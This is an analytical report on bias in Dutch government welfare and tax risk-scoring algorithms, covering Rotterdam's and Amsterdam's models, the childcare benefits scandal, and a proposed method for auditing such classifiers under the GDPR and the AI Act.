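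The model used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people by up to nine questions, such as whether they were female, and ended in a number. Each new tree was built to correct the errors of the previous ones, and the sum of the numbers determined the risk score. One input recorded a person's language using codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, which Rotterdam could not explain, yet people with this code were overrepresented in the high-risk group. An official would have struggled to defend a written rule that added points for an unexplained code.

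The journalists first compared the scores of different groups in the original data. They then changed one characteristic for everybody in copies of the data. To test gender, for example, they scored everyone once as a man and once as a woman. They counted a score as high risk if it fell in the top 10% of the training data.

The two methods could give quite different results. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole. When the journalists changed only whether people had a child, the ratio fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics. For gender, other characteristics partly hid the model's direct penalty for women. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone produced a gap of almost 0.02.

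Language had a larger effect. With all other inputs unchanged, people who struggled with Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people who spoke it well. The most unequal result came from combining characteristics, with a migrant mother more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Testing one input at a time would not have shown how strongly these disadvantages combined.

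The copies may include people who are very unlikely to exist, such as someone over 60 with a toddler. The journalists also did not know who in the training data had broken the rules, so they could show how the model treated certain characteristics, but not whether it made more mistakes about the people who had them.

The training data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in them were labelled as having broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Age was the most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores, but the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

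According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding violations. If random checks find violations in 21 of every 100 cases, the model would find them in about 32. DUO's process, which relied on three criteria and officials' judgment, found more than ten times as many cases of misuse as random selection. The comparison is not quite fair, because misuse was much rarer among students, which left more room for improvement. Still, it shows that a model with hundreds of inputs is not necessarily much better at finding violations.

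Rotterdam's code included a test for unequal treatment, but the city told the journalists it had not run the test. The city suspended the model in 2021 after other internal assessments found bias it could not remove. It later accepted the journalists' general findings and agreed that Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migration background.

### Reweighting Amsterdam's Smart Check

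Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its Smart Check model was meant to select welfare applications for further investigation, a task caseworkers normally did. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 inputs, none of which was an applicant's gender or ethnic background. The city also chose a type of model that lets people see how much each input contributes to a score.

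The first version of the model was biased anyway. In one test, it flagged 53.0% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 34.6% of Dutch nationals. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all foreign applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. But its flags were wrong less often for foreigners (a third) than for Dutch nationals (about 40%). The city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly.

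The city did this by reweighting the training data. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from applicants with a Western nationality and less to those from applicants with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and the label, and the gap in wrong flags almost disappeared. However, the gap between parents and other applicants grew, because the correction also changed the scores of people the city was not monitoring.

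Representatives of welfare recipients had objected long before the pilot. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how city staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The city reduced the number of inputs and removed age at the council's suggestion, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

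Reweighting could not have resolved that objection, which was to the city scoring applicants at all. The council's members had asked for specific changes, and the city made some of them, but the project manager thought the council was too emotional about the welfare system ever to approve. The council's doubts about the model turned out to be justified.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model led to more, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

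Part of the explanation is that over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. A cut-off suited to the training data was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 144 of 800 men and 176 of 800 women, that would also be a 22% difference, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about once in 20 tests. Even so, the city could not show that the model treated applicants equally, which was its condition for continuing.

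The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The model's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and gives its status as "out of use". The entry still lists more equal treatment and better selection than staff achieve among the model's advantages, though the pilot did not confirm either.

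Stopping the model did not make the selection of applicants neutral, because caseworkers took over again. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in their work but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

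## How to audit a deployed government classifier

There is no established method for auditing a system like the risk model. In *From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance*, Haitsma (2025), an AI governance consultant at the interior ministry, reports that for each of two Dutch systems, the student finance agency DUO's risk profile and the foreign ministry's screening of visa applications, different investigators used different methods and got different results. European law requires agencies to deal with discrimination by profiling systems, but according to Haitsma it leaves them considerable room to decide how. An agency that dislikes the result of one audit could therefore look for a method that gives a result it prefers. This is harder if the auditor publishes the method before anyone has seen the results.

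The Dutch record suggests the following order of work:

1. List every system that selects people, including simple rules, and the norms that apply to each, with their dates.
2. Map the process from the input data to the last consequence for the person.
3. Choose the groups, comparisons and thresholds, and publish them.
4. Collect the outcomes of checks, including checks on a random sample of people the system did not select.
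5. Measure the gaps and test the agency's explanations for them.
6. Ask the people affected, group by group, what they find acceptable.
7. Publish every entry, decide whether to keep, repair or stop the system, and repeat the audit after each change.

### Listing the systems and mapping the process

An incomplete list of systems can delay the testing of risky ones. In August 2025 the Data Protection Authority urgently asked the tax authority for a plan to test its automated selection tools (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)). The tax authority delivered the plan that December and aimed to test the tools with the greatest potential risk by 31 December 2026. But it did not expect to finish updating its list of tools until the end of 2026, according to the regulator's review of the plan (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan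 van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*). A risky tool missing from the first list could easily remain untested after the deadline. The tax authority replied that its high-priority tools were already on the list, but it could know this only about tools it had already identified. The plan also did not always make clear why a tool had a particular priority.

The tax authority tests each tool at three levels: its individual rules, the tool as a whole and the process around it. In the childcare case, an auditor would have found the nationality indicator by testing the rules, and unequal selection by testing the whole model. Only a test of the process would have revealed the hold on payments, the watch list and the passing of scores to the screening team. An auditor who tested only the rules might have approved the model in November 2018, a month after the office removed the nationality indicator.

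A central team at the tax authority will retest a sample of the results to see whether departments answer and weigh the questions in the same way. Given the conflicting audits Haitsma describes, it would be better still to have two teams, one of them from outside, test some tools independently and publish their disagreements. In an internal document published by the Eerste Kamer, the tax authority considered it logical for its analytics department to coordinate bias testing, partly because that department does work for the rest of the organisation. The department knows the tools well, but it could end up examining its own work.

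### Thresholds and the option to stop

The law sets no numerical limit, so a threshold can only trigger further work. An agency could, for instance, promise to explain any selection rate more than 1.25 times another group's, and to pause a system if the rate is more than three times as high. In 2018, the risk model and the high-benefit rule would both have exceeded the threshold for a pause. The checks on the final award would have stayed below the threshold for an explanation in 2018 but exceeded it in 2014.

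When the numbers are small, an audit may also have to conclude "cannot tell". If a system selects 10 of 1,000 people in one group and 5 of 1,000 in another, the first rate is twice the second, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.8. The data are therefore compatible with both no difference and a very large one, and an agency should not report this as "no discrimination found".

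Amnesty International rejects thresholds because it wants governments to stop risk profiling in social security altogether. It argues that even flawless data would lead to discriminatory results if the system's objective directs more scrutiny at marginalised people. It also warns against relying on statistics to prove that a system does not discriminate. That warning is justified, because a small average gap can hide a large one for a single origin group. Auditors should still measure, since the selection figures are some of the best evidence against the Dutch model. But they must be free to recommend stopping a system, and should compare it with alternatives that don't profile anyone, such as random checks.

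### A random sample of people the system did not select

A random sample has to be large enough to compare the groups. Suppose that 5% of applications contain an error, and that an auditor wants to estimate each group's error rate to within two percentage points. The number of random checks needed per group is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

Parents of foreign descent made up about 15% of recipients in 2018, so the office would have had to check nearly 3,000 parents at random to include 456 from this group. That is about two thirds of the number of childcare reviews the risk model triggered in a typical year. If the office had known each parent's descent, it could have drawn 456 parents from each group and needed only 912 checks. An office with less information about descent therefore has to check more people who are not suspected of anything.

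The office should keep paying parents during a random check, and officials should not know which files are random. Amnesty objects to treating random samples as the truth when building risk profiles. This objection is strong if officials judge one group more strictly. The office can partly address it by removing names from some files and having two officials judge each one separately, although other details may still reveal a parent's background.

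### Testing an explanation with limited data

Agencies often explain a gap by descent as a gap by income. An auditor can sometimes reject this explanation without seeing the model. Let *p*F and *p*D be the shares of parents of foreign and Dutch descent who have a low income. Suppose selection depends only on income, with a rate of *a* for low-income parents and a lower rate of *b* for everyone else. The ratio of the two groups' selection rates is then

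(*p*F *a* + (1 − *p*F) *b*) / (*p*D *a* + (1 − *p*D) *b*) ≤ *p*F / *p*D

if low incomes are more common among parents of foreign descent. The ratio reaches this limit only if the system never selects anyone with a higher income (*b* = 0).

In 2014 the risk model selected parents of foreign descent about 8.2 times as often as parents of Dutch descent. Income alone could explain this only if low incomes were at least 8.2 times as common among parents of foreign descent. If 60% of them had a low income, at most 7.4% of parents of Dutch descent could have had one. Under the same assumption, the limit for the high-benefit rule in 2018 would be about 17%, which makes income a more plausible explanation there. Statistics Netherlands could check these shares without access to either system.

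The limit holds for any yes-or-no characteristic, including a combination such as having a low income and no partner. An explanation that passes this test may still be wrong, so the auditor then has to compare selection rates among parents with the same income and family type.

### Asking people, repeating the audit and keeping the records

An agency should ask people what they think of a system while it can still change the system. The tax authority planned to start a pilot in autumn 2026 with a model that identifies taxpayers in difficulty so that staff can offer them help. Ministerie van Financiën's *Stand-van-zakenbrief Belastingdienst* (2026) describes plans to find out what taxpayers think of this service and of having their data used to contact them. The answers will be more useful if the tax authority reports them by group and includes people who declined help.

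The measurement should be repeated whenever the weights, inputs, cut-off, population or law changes, or when the scores are put to a new use. A model that changes every month cannot have a full audit each time, but the agency can calculate selection rates monthly and reserve the full audit for larger changes. The Data Protection Authority has asked the tax authority for monthly reports on its tests and will adjust its own follow-up checks to each tool's risk and impact.

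An audit may also take place years after a system has stopped running. *AI Debris* proposes that agencies preserve a record of a system's decisions when they withdraw it, and assign responsibility for reviewing and repairing the harm. For a risk model, the record would need to include each version's inputs and weights, the cut-off, the people selected and the outcomes of their checks.

An auditor should ask for a list of every place where the agency keeps records, including those its staff can no longer open, because an agency may keep records without searching them. On 30 September 2026 the Council of State ruled on a request from two people who wanted to know whether they were on the tax authority's blacklists. It found the finance minister's decision flawed, partly because the minister had not searched a sealed "data vault" and other restricted digital environments (Raad van State's *Minister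 van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026)).

### The risk model's profile

The table below applies the procedure to the childcare risk model. "Descent" refers to the Human Rights Institute's grouping.

| Norm | Evidence | Result | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unnecessary use of nationality | The list of inputs and the Data Protection Authority's investigation | Breach from at least March 2016 to October 2018 | How many selections the indicator changed |
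| No direct discrimination by race | The indicator separated Dutch citizens from everyone else | Disputed | A ruling on whether "not Dutch" counts as race |
| No unjustified indirect discrimination by race | The model selected 2.69% of parents of foreign descent and 0.33% of Dutch descent in 2014, and 0.91% and 0.16% in 2018 | Presumption of discrimination | Selection rates for parents with the same income and family form, and for other years |
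| Suitable for finding incorrect applications | Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of selected applications | Cannot tell | Outcomes of random checks under a fair reading of the conditions |
| Adequate impact assessment (GDPR, from 25 May 2018) | Management adopted one in March 2021, after shutting the model down | Breach | None that would change the result |
| No significant effect before meaningful human intervention (GDPR, from 25 May 2018) | The office withheld payments until an official decided | Probable breach, but no ruling | Number and length of the delays, by descent |
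| Proportionate recovery | Full recovery until October 2019 | No breach under the case law of the time, but a large gap under the later reading | Amounts reclaimed after selection by the model, by descent |
| Acceptable to affected parents | Parents challenged the outcome in 67 of 600 sampled files | Blank | Parents' views while the model was running |

Averaging these results would be meaningless. The missing impact assessment is one of the clearest breaches, but it probably did less harm than the recovery policy, which the courts upheld. Officials could reject a whole application over a missing document, so the 60 to 70% figure does not show that the classifier performed well. The randomly drawn applications in the training data would provide a baseline, though officials judged them under the same strict rules.

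Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of risk selection by Dutch public bodies, recounts that the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) advised in October 2024 that automated risk selection does not necessarily amount to such a decision. In its review of the tax authority's plan, the AP expects the tests to show that selection has no significant effect on a person until a human reviewer has intervened in a meaningful way. The reviewer must understand in outline how the tool reaches its results, have all the relevant information, be able to consider individual circumstances and have the power to change the outcome.

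In the childcare process, the hold on payments began before any official had looked at the file. A hold lasting months probably affected a low-income family significantly. Officials also did not know why the model had selected a file. Withholding this information may be justified, because a high score could make officials look harder for mistakes. An agency can get most of the benefits of both informing officials and withholding the score by training them in how the model works and showing them each file's score only after they have recorded a first judgment.

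### Three ways to obtain data on descent

Several of the missing figures require data on descent, which agencies usually do not hold and may not be allowed to collect. The Human Rights Institute could identify parents with a second nationality because the office had kept that information about Dutch citizens, a practice the Data Protection Authority found unlawful. An office that no longer keeps this information could not repeat the analysis for today's parents.

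| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage by a statistics office | The agency sends a list of people and outcomes and receives only group totals | The agency does not learn anyone's origin | Slow, and of little use for small groups |
| Surname inference | Software or researchers guess people's origins from their names | It needs no register of origins and covers people born in the country | Wrong guesses, and some groups' names are hard to distinguish |
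| Direct processing | The agency analyses sensitive data that it holds about individuals | It can investigate causes and repeat the test quickly | The agency could misuse the data, and often does not have them |

Linkage, which DUO's audit used, works well for comparing two large groups once a year but less well for frequent or detailed tests. In 2018 the risk model selected only about 75 parents of foreign descent a month. Dividing them among ten origin groups would leave seven or eight in each, which is too few for a reliable comparison and might make individuals identifiable.

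Inferring minority status from surnames tends to make gaps in selection rates look smaller. Suppose that 15% of 10,000 people belong to a minority, and that a system selects 3% of the minority and 1% of the majority. Researchers recognise 70% of the minority by surname and wrongly assign 5% of the majority to it. The apparent minority then contains 1,050 people from the minority and 425 from the majority, and its selection rate is 2.4%. The rate for everyone else is 1.1%. The measured ratio is about 2.2, although the true ratio is 3.

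This assumes that the errors are unrelated to selection. If officials respond to names, they may treat people with recognisable surnames differently from others of the same origin. The auditor then wants to know how officials react to the surname itself, so surnames are better suited to testing officials' decisions than to testing a model that never used names. The resulting file is also sensitive, because it marks people as probably Turkish or Moroccan even when the guess is wrong.

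For routine audits, linkage is the best default because it keeps data on origin away from the people who select files for checks. Direct processing is more useful when the agency has already found a gap and needs to know which input or step caused it.

### The regulator's exception and the AI Act

In 2026 the Data Protection Authority allowed the tax authority, in exceptional cases, to directly process special categories of personal data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, to test its selection tools for bias (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*). The tax authority must already hold the data lawfully, the use must be strictly necessary to prevent discrimination, and people's rights need extra protection. The permission is temporary and applies only to the current testing programme. Meanwhile, the tax authority has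 to look for a permanent solution, possibly through experimental legislation.

The permission covers only data the tax authority already holds, which greatly limits what it can achieve. A tax return may reveal someone's religion through a deduction for gifts to a church, for example, but it does not normally record ethnic origin. The authority may therefore be able to test for some kinds of discrimination itself but still need a statistics office to test for ethnic discrimination, the kind that made the childcare scandal notorious.

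The permission does not cover using such data to select people. The tax authority may not correct a bias simply by adding the protected characteristic to the tool and giving it a weight. The Data Protection Authority also warned that correcting bias can make a system less accurate and must not lead to arbitrary results, but it did not explain how to correct it. It is therefore unclear whether an agency could, as Amsterdam did, use nationality to reweight the training data but not to score applicants.

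Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a similar exception. It allows developers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Unlike the regulator's letter, the exception is not limited to one organisation.

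The same article requires measures to detect and reduce bias in high-risk systems, and Article 27 requires public authorities to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. The Act also requires risk and quality management, as Haitsma notes. These duties have their own starting dates, which EU lawmakers can change, so they belong in the dated list of norms. Until the assessment duty applies, a missing assessment does not breach the Act, though it may be bad practice or breach another law. The GDPR and equal-treatment law apply in the meantime.

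The Act is also a poor guide to which systems need an audit. Its definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The high-benefit rule would probably fall outside that definition, even though it selected people unequally.

### Impact assessments and the algorithm register

An impact assessment is a forecast, usually made before a system runs, while an audit measures what happened. The tax authority's test framework draws on two Dutch forms of impact assessment, one for data protection and one for human rights (the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes, or IAMA). An assessment is most useful to a later auditor if it contains predictions that could be proved wrong. An auditor can easily check the prediction that "no group's selection rate will be more than 1.25 times another's" but would struggle to check that "the risk of discrimination is low".

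Outsiders can start with the public algorithm register, but agencies write the entries themselves, and parts of the Rotterdam and Amsterdam entries are doubtful. Entries would be more reliable if they included the date of the last audit, the selection rates by group and a link to the full results.

Staff at the tax authority have asked whether a privacy statement and a register entry together provide enough transparency. They probably do not for someone under review, because a person who doesn't know that software selected her has no reason to consult a register. If the letter asking her for documents also told her about the selection, she would learn of it in time to object. The Data Protection Authority planned to start its own project in the second half of 2026 on how the tax authority informs people about selection tools.

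### The tax authority's failed checks

In November 2026 the Data Protection Authority reported that the tax authority did not meet the requirements in ten of the twelve areas it examined. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the tax authority could not show that humans intervened meaningfully in decisions involving algorithms, and did too little to prevent discrimination by its automated selection criteria. It also gave too many employees access to personal data in some systems, and did not sufficiently record who had viewed which data.

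The figure of ten out of twelve does not measure discrimination, because the areas range from human intervention to the use of citizen service numbers in payment references. Some officials may intervene meaningfully even if their organisation cannot prove it. However, the burden of proof is on the tax authority, and incomplete access records make it harder to find out whether staff have misused data.

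The finding also shows how long it takes to get from a plan to a working audit. In February 2026 the regulator had called the tax authority's plan for its selection tools a solid basis for improvement, but warned that success depended on carrying it out (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The November report covers 2024 to mid-2026 (*Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026)), so it came too early to judge the tests due by the end of 2026. The tax authority was dissatisfied with the results and said it would look for ways to speed up the improvements, but expected to need several more years to put data protection in order everywhere. That is a long time to keep using a high-risk tool whose effects nobody has measured, so it would be reasonable to suspend such tools if they miss their testing deadline.

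### An algorithm that offers help

The benefits office, which is now separate from the tax authority, has used an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") since 2022. It identifies parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit and who need help reporting changes in their income or living situation on time. The office can then offer them a personal adviser. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), relaying an article in the newspaper de Volkskrant, reports that more than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and that the office had found the great majority of them through the algorithm.

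In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported serious flaws in the algorithm. The court was concerned that the office could use what parents told their advisers for supervision or fraud work, because staff looking for misuse could read the advisers' notes. In December 2026 the office was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the register.

If the algorithm were stopped, parents who would have received early help might end up in debt. The office's intentions also seem good. But it described the risk model as error prevention too, and officials later used that model's scores for other purposes. An auditor would need to look at what happens to the notes as well as the algorithm's stated purpose.

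To interpret the selection rates, an auditor also needs to know what selection leads to. Suppose the algorithm selects 4% of parents of foreign descent and 2% of parents of Dutch descent, and both groups need help equally often. If selection leads only to help, parents of Dutch descent are at a disadvantage. If the notes also lead to fraud checks, parents of foreign descent may be worse off. The auditor would have to find out who opened the notes and how often a check followed.

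The office can fix part of the problem without statistics on descent by stopping staff who look for misuse from reading the notes. It could also register the algorithm and inform parents about who has access to what they say. A parent who knew that a fraud investigator might read the notes could reasonably refuse the help, or keep quiet about the change she needed to report.
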